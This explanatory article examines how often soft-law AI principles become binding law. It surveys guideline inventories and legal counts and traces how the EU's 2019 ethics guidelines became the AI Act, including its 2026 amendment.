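# Why soft-law AI principles so rarely become binding rules

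## What are soft-law AI principles, and what makes a rule binding?

AI principles are general statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence, such as that a system should treat people fairly or that its makers should answer for the harm it does. Governments, companies, research groups and international organisations have published hundreds of them since 2016. Almost all are soft law, the lawyers' term for principles, guidelines, codes and standards that create expectations but that no authority can directly enforce. Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties, which create legal duties that a court or agency can enforce.

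The word "directly" matters in that definition. *Soft law 2.0*, a worldwide review of AI programmes by Arizona State University researchers, uses it too, and points out that ignoring soft law can still have consequences for an organisation. An insurer may make compliance a condition of cover, and a funder or a leading journal may do the same for a grant or a publication. A firm's reputation may also suffer. However, the firm does not face a fine or a court judgment for breaching the text itself.

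### The main documents, 2016 to 2023

Companies and researchers wrote the first well-known principles of this period, and governments followed.

| Date | Document | Issuer | What it called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Tenets of the Partnership on AI | Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft | Open research, dialogue with the public, and AI that benefits as many people as possible |
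| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Participants in a California conference of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | 23 principles, among them safety, AI goals that match human values, shared benefits, and no arms race in autonomous weapons |
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly wealthy states | Fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability from those who build or run AI, plus supporting policies from governments |
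| November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture | Ethical impact assessments, human oversight, and no use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct | The G7 governments | Testing before and after release, public reports on what a system can and cannot do, shared information on incidents, and marks such as watermarks on AI-generated content |

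The lawyer Marco Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, discusses all of these except Asilomar and notes that none carries a legal penalty. They differ in how much government support and oversight they have. More than 40 countries have endorsed the OECD Principles, which the organisation updated in 2024. UNESCO expects its member states to report periodically on what they have done. The Partnership on AI publishes guidance but has no supervisory authority.

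*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, then at ETH Zurich, compared 84 AI ethics documents. Five ideas appeared in more than half of them: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoidance of harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No idea appeared in all 84. The paper also found that documents using the same word often differed on what it meant, why it mattered and who should act on it.

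Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center coded 36 prominent documents for *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and found eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document. Their sample was smaller and chosen for prominence, which probably explains some of the closer agreement. Both surveys predate UNESCO's Recommendation and the Hiroshima code, and they cover only what people wrote down, not what anyone did afterward.

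### Texts that could become law, and texts that could not

Among the 84 guidelines in the Zurich collection, 19 came from private companies and 18 from government agencies. Treating them alike distorts any judgment about how seldom principles become law. A ministry that publishes principles can later draft a bill, and a government that endorses the OECD's text can legislate to match it. Google cannot legislate, and its AI principles were never a draft statute. Like Deutsche Telekom's guidelines, they guide the company's own employees and give the public some idea of what to expect. Of the 634 programmes that Arizona State researchers collected, 18% were purely internal, while the other 82% were also meant to influence outsiders. It is a mistake to count an internal code as a failed law, because it was never meant to become one.

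Some documents fall between these groups. The people who signed the Asilomar principles could not make law, but the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons makes little sense except as a demand on governments.

Even governments that could legislate often choose not to. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states, firms and activists frequently prefer softer forms because these solve some problems better. Soft law can be adopted quickly, which is an obvious attraction for AI. The OECD's expert group first met in September 2018, and ministers adopted the Principles the following May. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's transparency duties began to apply in August 2026. Soft law is also easier to change, since any organisation can start or amend a programme without a legislature. It can also apply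 across borders. UNESCO's Recommendation covers 193 member states, far more than any parliament can legislate for.

Soft law is also easy to agree on. A government gives up little by signing a text that nobody can enforce against it, so governments that disagree about a great deal can still sign together. The resulting texts are usually vague, and diplomats often knowingly accept this. Critics suspect that companies also favor soft law because they want to prevent legislation.

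### Three ways in which a rule can bind

In practice, rules bind to different degrees and in different respects. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper by political scientists and lawyers about international agreements, replaces the two-way division between soft and hard law with three scales.

*Obligation* is the extent to which a rule legally binds the people or states it covers, so that others can judge their conduct under the rules and procedures of law. An unconditional duty ranks highest. Treaties with escape clauses rank lower, as do treaties that oblige a state only to "endeavor" to do something. Texts whose signatories expressly deny any intent to be legally bound rank lowest.

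*Precision* is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, while "Do not drive recklessly" is a standard, which means somebody has to decide afterwards, on the facts, whether a driver broke it.

*Delegation* is how much authority the parties have given outsiders, such as courts, arbitrators or agencies, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps add to it.

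Obligation, precision and delegation can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any third party. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on security and human rights, is moderately precise, but its signatories explicitly made it non-binding. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, vaguely forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves judges to work out what that covers. Abbott and colleagues still rank that kind of law as nearly equal to the hardest law, because the courts have built up increasingly precise precedent around it. In ranking the possible combinations, they give the most weight to obligation, then delegation, then precision.

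Vague wording does little damage to a law with a strong court or agency behind it. Without such a body, Abbott and colleagues point out, the actors a norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. A company that signs up to "fairness" under a voluntary code, for example, decides for itself what fairness requires and whether it has complied. On the three scales, the OECD Principles score low for obligation and precision, and they delegate little more than monitoring to the OECD. The Hiroshima code is more detailed, so it scores higher for precision but no higher for obligation.

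Abbott and colleagues deliberately left a rule's content and effect out of the scheme. A non-binding declaration and a statute can contain the same demand. They did not count actual compliance or implementation as part of legalisation, because doing so would make it impossible to ask whether law changes behaviour. A rule may therefore rate highly on all three scales while nobody applies it.

Rules can also become more binding or more precise over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was largely aspirational, and a later covenant turned much of it into binding obligations with modest institutions to oversee them. Protection of the ozone layer began in 1985 with a convention that was binding but mainly urged states to act. Two years later, states added the far more precise Montreal Protocol.

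### One norm through five stages

Hardening is the process by which a non-binding norm becomes an enforceable duty. It has five stages: somebody states the norm, a public body endorses it, a lawmaker enacts it, the duty comes into force, and an authority enforces it against someone. The norm "tell people they are dealing with an AI" is a useful example because it is simple and has advanced far through these stages.

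In *Turing's Red Flag* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a rule that autonomous systems identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The title refers to old British laws that made a person with a red flag walk ahead of a motor vehicle. In 2019 the European Union's expert group on AI included a similar right in its ethics guidelines, and Fjeld and colleagues found the idea often enough to list it as a separate principle.

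Governments endorsed the OECD Principles in May 2019. The transparency passage commits those who build or run AI to making people aware that they are interacting with it.

The European Union **enacted** the norm in Article 50 of the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. Providers, the Act's term for developers, must design their systems so that users know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The stages need not come in order, because California passed its law before the OECD's endorsement. Its governor signed the law in September 2018, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, under *Bolstering Online Transparency Act (BOT Act/SB 1001)*. California's version is much narrower than the norm. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *AB 410* (2025), it forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order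 to sell something or sway a vote, and disclosure protects the user of the bot from liability. The law doesn't cover a chatbot that passes for human without such an aim.

Other legislatures have made the same idea binding in different ways. In Maine, a business must disclose its bot if the bot may mislead consumers into thinking it is human, and a plaintiff need not show that it actually misled anyone, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). New Jersey limits the duty to the sale or advertising of goods and real estate but requires disclosure at the start of the interaction. New York's rule for AI companions, chatbots that people use for company or emotional support, is the most exact of these. It requires a notice at the start and again at least every three hours, with civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to the law firm Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions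 Are Now in Effect*. Maine's rule is a standard in Abbott and colleagues' sense, while New York's is nearly as precise as a speed limit.

California's law took effect on 1 July 2019. The European duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission and national authorities also gained their enforcement powers, according to *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Soft law remains in use after binding rules take effect. The Commission has issued non-binding guidelines on Article 50, which it intends to shape how national authorities apply the duty, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. The Commission has also approved a voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content that companies can follow to show that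 they comply with the marking and labelling rules.

**Enforced.** There is little evidence of enforcement so far. In Europe, enforcement of the EU AI Act depends largely on national bodies, which governments had until 2 August 2025 to name. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted contact points for only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. By 17 June, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine states had named both of the authorities that the Act requires. There appears to be no public record of a fine under Article 50, though the power to impose one dates only from August 2026.

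Seven years on, the difficulty with California's 2018 law is that it relies on another statute for enforcement. It gives individuals no right to sue, and the attorney general has to act through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. When legislators considered extending the law's duty to all bots in 2025, the committee's amendments included an express enforcement mechanism.

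China has the clearest penalties, though for a related norm, that people should be able to tell when content is machine-made. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, found that three ByteDance services had not properly labelled AI-generated material. It ordered them to correct this and penalised those responsible. Reuters reported the case in *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) but gave no details of the penalties. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports that an earlier campaign led to action against 13,421 accounts. That figure also covers impersonation and invented news stories, so fewer accounts were penalised for missing labels alone.

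Five Chinese government departments jointly issued a newer rule on chatbots themselves, which took effect on 15 July 2026, as Science and Technology Daily reported in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). The rule requires providers of human-like services to keep a label on display reminding users that they are dealing with an AI, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

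## How many AI principles have become binding rules?

No study seems to have tracked a list of AI principles to see whether each one became law. Researchers have instead counted non-binding documents, binding provisions in a group of countries, and laws that mention AI. By most of these counts, binding rules appear to be a minority, but their share depends heavily on the choice of numerator and denominator.

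### The 634 programmes

The largest collection of AI soft law is the Arizona State University database. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who worked on it with the law professor Gary Marchant, said in a Carnegie Council interview, *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), that they wanted to find every use of soft law to govern AI, whatever the issue, institution or jurisdiction. They included programmes that met the definition of soft law, dealt with the governance of AI methods or applications, and had appeared by the end of 2019. They found 634, the earliest from 2001, and labelled each with up to 107 variables and themes.

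About 90% of the 634 soft-law programmes date from 2017 to 2019, according to Gutierrez and Marchant's *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by Brookings. The public sector created 36% of them. The researchers classify only 158 as "principles". More than half are recommendations or strategies, and the rest include standards, certification schemes and a dozen moratoria or bans, according to *Soft law 2.0*.

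About 30% of the programmes, roughly 190, publicly mention a mechanism for enforcement or implementation. This count is generous, since it includes steps such as training staff or setting up an internal committee as well as more demanding ones such as third-party verification.

The database ends in December 2019, before UNESCO's Recommendation, the Hiroshima code and most AI legislation. It also doesn't track what happened to the programmes it describes, so it gives their number but not the share that became binding rules.

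### What binds in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the rules instead. It covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, from Japan and the UK to Kenya and Peru. None of them hosts a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, so the study excludes the United States and China.

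Five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and did not accept summaries or news reports as sources. They included an instrument if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or contained provisions aimed at risks specific to such models. That left 101 instruments. They then extracted the provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents, normally making one record for each section of an instrument.

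Each record has one code for the legal form of the instrument: hard law, soft law, strategy, or a non-binding text such as a bill that has not passed. A second code covers the force of the wording, such as "must", "should" or "shall not". A language model helped extract about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each of those against the original text. When a completed search found nothing on a subject, the team recorded the absence. They ended with 382 provisions and 205 absences.

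Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the UK 12 and South Korea 8. About half the jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. The wording is a poor guide to legal force, since most of the 94 provisions that use "must" are outside binding law.

The share of provisions that are binding varies widely by subject. About half of the 90 prohibitions on particular uses of AI are binding. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluating models (about 4%) are binding, and only four of those six require anyone to carry out an evaluation. The paper's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the body lists Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act beside Article 55 of the EU AI Act as reaching the company that built the model. On the paper's own evidence, two jurisdictions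 impose such a duty, the EU and South Korea.

Schwab and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the gap between subjects. Prohibitions are most common where criminal or online-safety law already forbade the conduct, so legislatures only had to extend an existing rule to the AI version. There was no such rule to extend for testing general-purpose models.

The 22% is the share of existing provisions that were binding on one date, not a success rate for principles. It would fall if the British government published fifty more recommendations, even though no principle had failed. Many of the binding provisions never began as AI principles. All 12 of the UK's, for instance, are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The 297 non-binding provisions include some from bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria that may still pass, and others from texts that explain how to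 comply with an existing law, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

The figure also depends on the sample. The study chose its jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random and warns against generalising from them. Its categories come partly from the EU AI Act, which helps the EU score well. It left out voluntary company commitments, and including them would have lowered the binding share. It also found that few binding instruments define the models in question, which is a problem of vague drafting.

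### How the denominator changes the answer

If 20 of the Arizona State programmes had led to a statute or regulation, and all 20 were statements of principle by public bodies, the rate would be much higher among such statements than among all the programmes. The figure of 20 is hypothetical because nobody has counted.

| Denominator | Number of documents | Rate if 20 became binding |
|---|---|---|
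| All programmes | 634 | 3% |
| Programmes made by the public sector | About 228 | 9% |
| Public-sector documents classed as principles (assuming the same 36% share) | About 57 | 35% |

The rate depends on which inventory is used. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, listed more than 150 frameworks and guidelines by June 2020, according to Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*. The Berkman Klein Center coded 36 and the Zurich team 84. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international AI and AI-related standards. Counting each of those standards as a principle that failed to become law would make the rate look much smaller.

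The share of principles that have become binding is much higher if one counts ideas instead of documents. General transparency appears in 43% of the Arizona State programmes, or about 273 of them, and nearly all of those stayed voluntary. But the idea has already become law, in the EU's duty to disclose chatbots and in several American states. Fairness has too, at least in places. New York City's Local Law 144, as Faveri and colleagues describe, forbids employers to use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Privacy had its own statutes long before anyone wrote AI principles. So at least three of the five ideas that the Zurich team found in most guidelines, or 60%, are binding somewhere.

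I would not average these rates, since they answer different questions. The public documents are the fairest base for asking why governments do not legislate their own principles, and on that base "rarely" looks right even if the true number is several times my invented 20. The rate for ideas measures whether a principle can become law anywhere.

### Counting the laws themselves

Legislatures have passed a growing number of laws that mention AI. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index, counted 96 national AI laws passed in the G20 countries from 2016 to 2025. The United States passed 25, South Korea 17, France and Japan 10 each, Italy 9, the UK 6, and Canada and China one each. The count covers laws of every kind, whether or not they grew out of AI principles. For becoming law to be the ordinary outcome, more than 100 of the 228 or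 so public programmes would have to have done so. The total of 96 laws makes that unlikely, although a single law can absorb several documents.

The 96 is only a rough count of binding AI rules. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) republishes the series and explains that each law counts once, however many AI provisions it contains and however important it is. The series counts only one law for China, where ministries and agencies issue most binding AI rules without a vote of the legislature. The country totals also leave out the EU AI Act. They include laws that put few duties on anyone, such as Japan's 2025 AI act, which mainly promotes research and use and sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister.

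American states have passed far more AI laws than Congress. An earlier edition of Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counted one state AI law in 2016 and 49 by 2023, and the 2026 edition counted 150 in 2025 alone. *Policy and Governance* counts only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it includes a law that mentions AI in passing but leaves out one that regulates "automated decision systems" without using the phrase.

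Other trackers give very different counts. For the same year, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) counts roughly 100 laws in 38 states. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, lists only 26 notable laws in its chart *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026), 16 of them state laws from 2025. Not all 26 restrict AI. One, a Montana act, protects the right to own and use computing resources against government limits.

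The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers and their staff, counted 86 AI bills aimed at the private sector in 2023 and 589 in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). These figures are for bills introduced, and most bills never become law. The count also depends on how a relevant bill is defined. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found 210 bills in 2025 that could affect private-sector AI.

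The 2026 sessions followed a similar pattern. Lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) from the startup advocacy group Engine, and broad frameworks lost ground to narrower rules on particular products and uses. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted more than 100 by 1 July. That is about 7% of the bills, compared with under 10% in 2025 on Jamison and Palacios Figueroa's numbers. These rates are for bills, which are already much closer to becoming law than principles are.

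### Five countries, counted at different stages

The rate also depends on the stage at which one stops counting. Japan, South Korea, Canada, the UK and Brazil are a useful test because they all belong to the G20, which adopted AI principles in Osaka in 2019. The table compares Stanford HAI's counts with the position that Schwab and colleagues recorded on 30 July 2026, and adds Faveri and colleagues' account of the Canadian bill.

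| Country | National AI laws, 2016–2025 | General AI statute | Binding rules on general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 10 | Yes, a 2025 act to promote AI | None; ministries rely on guidelines and purchasing conditions |
| South Korea | 17 | Yes, the 2025 Framework Act | 8 provisions, including duties on model developers |
| Canada | 1 | No; the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when the government prorogued Parliament | A few, but no general duties on developers |
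| UK | 6 | No | 12 provisions in two statutes on online safety and crime, none of them on model developers |
| Brazil | 3 | No; a 2023 bill was still before the legislature | 18 provisions, in rules for courts and elections and in criminal law |

All five jurisdictions have endorsed AI principles, but how many have enacted them depends on what counts as enactment. Two, Japan and South Korea, have a general AI statute, and only South Korea has one in force that binds the companies that build models. Four have at least one binding rule on general-purpose AI, however narrow. Japan is the exception, despite its general statute.

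Enforcement is harder to measure. Schwab and colleagues coded texts and formal powers, but did not observe whether authorities act. They found 31 public bodies dedicated to AI across the twenty jurisdictions, only four of which have enforcement powers. One of the four exists only in a Kenyan bill. None is in the five countries above, where enforcement falls to older regulators that also have other duties.

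Accountability is among the most common AI principles, and one concrete version of it requires companies that provide AI systems to report serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues found nine provisions of this kind. They count three as binding and in force, all in EU law, and only two of those set both a deadline and a fine.

Guidance can also have force without being legally binding. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. A count of statutes leaves out this kind of pressure, which works because the issuing body already has power over the firm for other reasons. It has little effect on a foreign model developer that needs neither a licence nor a government contract.

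### How long privacy took

Seven years may be too short a time to judge. Data protection is the closest comparison, because the OECD issued the early principles there too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) traces the development from the OECD's privacy guidelines through the Council of Europe's Convention 108 and the EU's 1995 directive to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

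The OECD adopted its privacy guidelines in 1980, and the Council of Europe opened its binding data protection convention for signature a year later. The EU adopted its data protection directive in 1995 and the GDPR, with its much larger fines, in 2016. The GDPR began to apply in 2018. India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, 43 years after the guidelines, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy statute.

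AI principles have moved into law quickly compared with the OECD's privacy guidelines. In 1987, seven years after the privacy guidelines were adopted, the Council of Europe's data protection convention was in force and Britain had a 1984 statute, but no one had yet proposed an EU directive. By 2026, seven years after the OECD adopted its AI Principles, the EU had enacted its AI Act and South Korea its Framework Act.

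The comparison with privacy law makes AI's record look better than it is in one respect. Sweden had a data protection law in 1973 and France in 1978, so the OECD's privacy guidelines were partly based on rules that some countries already applied, and the 1995 directive could rely on regulators with years of experience. The EU AI Act had no similar rules or regulators to build on. The EU adopted it five years after the OECD's AI principles, and most member states have been late in naming the authorities that are supposed to enforce it.

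## How did the EU's ethics guidelines become the AI Act?

The European Union is the fullest example of a public body turning its own AI principles into law. In April 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission, the EU's executive, published voluntary guidelines with seven requirements for "trustworthy AI". Five years later the AI Act made six of them at least partly binding, mostly for high-risk systems, and left the other almost wholly voluntary. In 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties days before the first of them were due to apply.

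### From expert group to Official Journal

Law was part of the plan from the beginning. The Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 promised an adequate "ethical and legal framework", and in June the Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group had 52 members from universities, companies and campaign groups. The Commission asked them for ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, and for a separate paper advising the EU and national governments on policy, including regulation.

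The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and issued the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines start from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), derive the seven requirements from them, and end with questions developers can ask about a particular system. According to Smuha, the group went into this detail because it feared that signing up to a voluntary text could become an "empty PR-exercise". The Commission welcomed the guidelines in a formal communication the same day, so the seven requirements passed the first two stages of hardening, stated and endorsed, together.

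The Commission then piloted the questions from 26 June to 1 December 2019, according to its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the group issued a revised checklist in July 2020. More than 350 organisations took part. The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concluded from their replies that existing law already covered some of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors no rule dealt specifically with transparency, traceability or human oversight.

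In that White Paper, published on 19 February 2020, the Commission chose what to make binding. It proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk AI on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, plus special rules for remote biometric identification. These resemble the expert group's requirements, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge noted in *Europe initiates AI regulation introducing the principle of trustworthy AI* (2020). The list omitted societal and environmental well-being.

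The White Paper's test for high risk looked at both the sector and the particular use, with exceptions such as recruitment. The think tank cep objected in *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* that the definition was too imprecise to give companies legal certainty. When the Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, it replaced the test with two criteria that were more concrete. A system would be high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that EU law already regulated, or if its use appeared on a list that included hiring, credit scoring and border control.

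The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, spent three years on the proposal. They agreed on a text in December 2023, and Parliament gave its final approval in March 2024 and the Council in May. Their largest addition was a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the guidelines had not treated separately.

Parliament also wanted an article requiring everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow general principles taken almost word for word from the guidelines. The article would have applied to all AI systems, whatever their risk, but the final text left it out. The principles remain in recital 27, part of the Act's preamble, where they are described as non-binding and suggested as a basis for voluntary codes. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. Its duties were due to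 start in stages over the next three years.

### What each requirement became

The lawyer Pasqua traces the Act's duties on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to the 2019 guidelines, and recital 27 supports this. That link does not settle how much of each requirement survived. The article numbers below refer to the Act as amended in 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended text with the changes marked.

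| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Main articles of the Act | How exact the duty is | What stayed voluntary or outside the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14, 26, 27 | Mostly a broad standard: oversight must match the risk. One exact rule: as a general matter, two people must confirm a remote biometric identification | Oversight of systems that are not high-risk |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15; 55 for the most capable general-purpose models | Broad: an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Numerical thresholds, which the Act leaves to technical standards |
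| Privacy and data governance | 10 | A detailed list with soft edges: data must be "sufficiently representative" | Privacy itself, which the GDPR already governed |
| Transparency | 11, 12, 13, 50, 86 | The most exact: a set list of documents, logs kept for at least six months, disclosure of chatbots | Explanations of decisions by systems that are not high-risk |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 16 | Broad: providers must look for bias and reduce it, with no measure of how much is too much | Diverse development teams and consultation of the people affected |
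| Societal and environmental well-being | 95; 55 for the most capable general-purpose models | No general duty | Nearly everything |
| Accountability | 17, 43, 72, 73, 85, 99 | Fairly exact: as a rule, 15 days to report a serious incident; fines with fixed ceilings | Compensation for people whom AI harms |

The biggest change from the guidelines to the Act was in scope. The guidelines were for anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI in their work, while Articles 9 to 15 of the Act cover only high-risk systems. A company whose chatbot recommends films has to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, but has few other duties under the Act. In exchange for the narrower scope, the wording became firmer. The guidelines advise "proper oversight mechanisms" and name some ways to provide them. Article 14 requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand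 its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it.

The fairness principle became a less precise rule. A provider of hiring software must examine its training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them. The Act does not specify a statistical test or a tolerable gap between groups, so two firms could reach different results and both plausibly claim to comply.

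Societal and environmental well-being is the clearest example of a principle in the guidelines that did not become a binding rule. The guidelines asked that AI benefit all people, including future generations, and that its makers consider other living beings. Under Article 95 of the Act, the EU's AI Office and national governments are to encourage voluntary codes of conduct on matters such as energy efficiency. The Act does contain a few related binding rules. Developers of general-purpose models must document their known or estimated energy consumption, and serious environmental harm caused by a high-risk system counts as a reportable incident. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which the Act defines to include negative effects on society as a whole. Developers of other AI have no such general duty, and the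 Act does not require anyone to reduce energy use.

The Act restricts some uses of AI that the guidelines only listed as concerns. The guidelines ended with a short list of "critical concerns": the tracking of individuals, covert AI systems, citizen scoring and lethal autonomous weapons. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, complained in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that the group had first called such uses "red lines" and then dropped the phrase. The Act bans social scoring, forbids most police use of live facial recognition in public places and requires chatbots to identify themselves. It does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes military AI.

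### Why the Commission could do this

Under the EU treaties, Parliament and the Council can, with few exceptions, pass a law only if the Commission has proposed it. Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal, as it did on AI ethics and AI liability in October 2020, but it cannot draft one itself. The Commission, which had ordered and endorsed the ethics guidelines, therefore also decided whether to propose a bill. The OECD and UNESCO have no such power and must wait for each member government to act.

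In July 2019, while seeking Parliament's approval to become Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen had also publicly promised to put forward legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days. Only the White Paper came out in that time, and the bill followed nearly 17 months after she took office. But relying on the guidelines alone would have meant breaking a promise that had helped her win the presidency.

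The Commission also had a legal template. Since the 1980s the EU has regulated products such as toys, lifts and medical devices in roughly the same way:

1. Legislators write general safety requirements into law.
2. European standards bodies turn them into technical specifications, and a manufacturer that follows these enjoys a legal presumption of compliance.
3. The manufacturer, or for some products an outside assessor, checks the product before sale and attaches the CE mark.
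4. National authorities inspect products on the market and can order their withdrawal.

The Act applies this method to high-risk AI. The expert group had already done part of the work, because its list of requirements, with questions to ask about each system, looks much like a safety assessment. The method also suited the EU's legal powers. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows common rules where differing national ones would obstruct trade. Smuha writes that Denmark, Finland and Germany started their own ethics exercises in 2018, and considers the resulting confusion bad for a single market.

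Of these conditions, the product-safety template probably had the most influence on which requirements became exact duties. An assessor can check a system's logs, documents and stop button before sale. But a product's effect on democracy or the climate depends on how many people use it and for what, and product-safety law has no procedure for assessing that. The Commission's power to propose legislation and its president's promise applied equally to all seven requirements, so they cannot explain why one of them did not become an exact duty.

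### The liability directive

The Commission's power to propose a law does not guarantee its adoption. The guidelines' accountability requirement included redress for people harmed by AI. *European Commission Sets Out Approach On The Future Regulation Of AI*, from the law firm Cooley, noted that the White Paper came with plans to amend safety and liability law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive.

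The directive would have made it easier to win compensation under national fault-based rules. Under those rules, a job applicant who suspects that screening software discriminated against her has to show that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused her rejection, but the evidence is inside a system she cannot see. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If she proved a relevant breach of duty, the court could also have presumed, subject to rebuttal, that the breach had caused the system's output.

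Industry groups opposed the proposal, and governments made little progress on it. In February 2025 the Commission said it expected no agreement and would withdraw the directive, which it formally did later that year.

A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, fills part of the gap. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss. It would not help the job applicant, whose loss is of a different kind and who still has to rely on discrimination and data protection law.

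### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025. The proposal became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and the presidents of both signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service, gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the Official Journal is the authoritative record.

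The main change was to the dates. Duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, moved by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once it found that standards and other support were ready, and by those two dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council made the dates fixed.

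The postponement also enlarges an existing exemption. The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterward. According to the amendment's preamble, selling a single unit before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without complying. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Because AI products change often, the exemption's effect will depend on which changes regulators consider significant.

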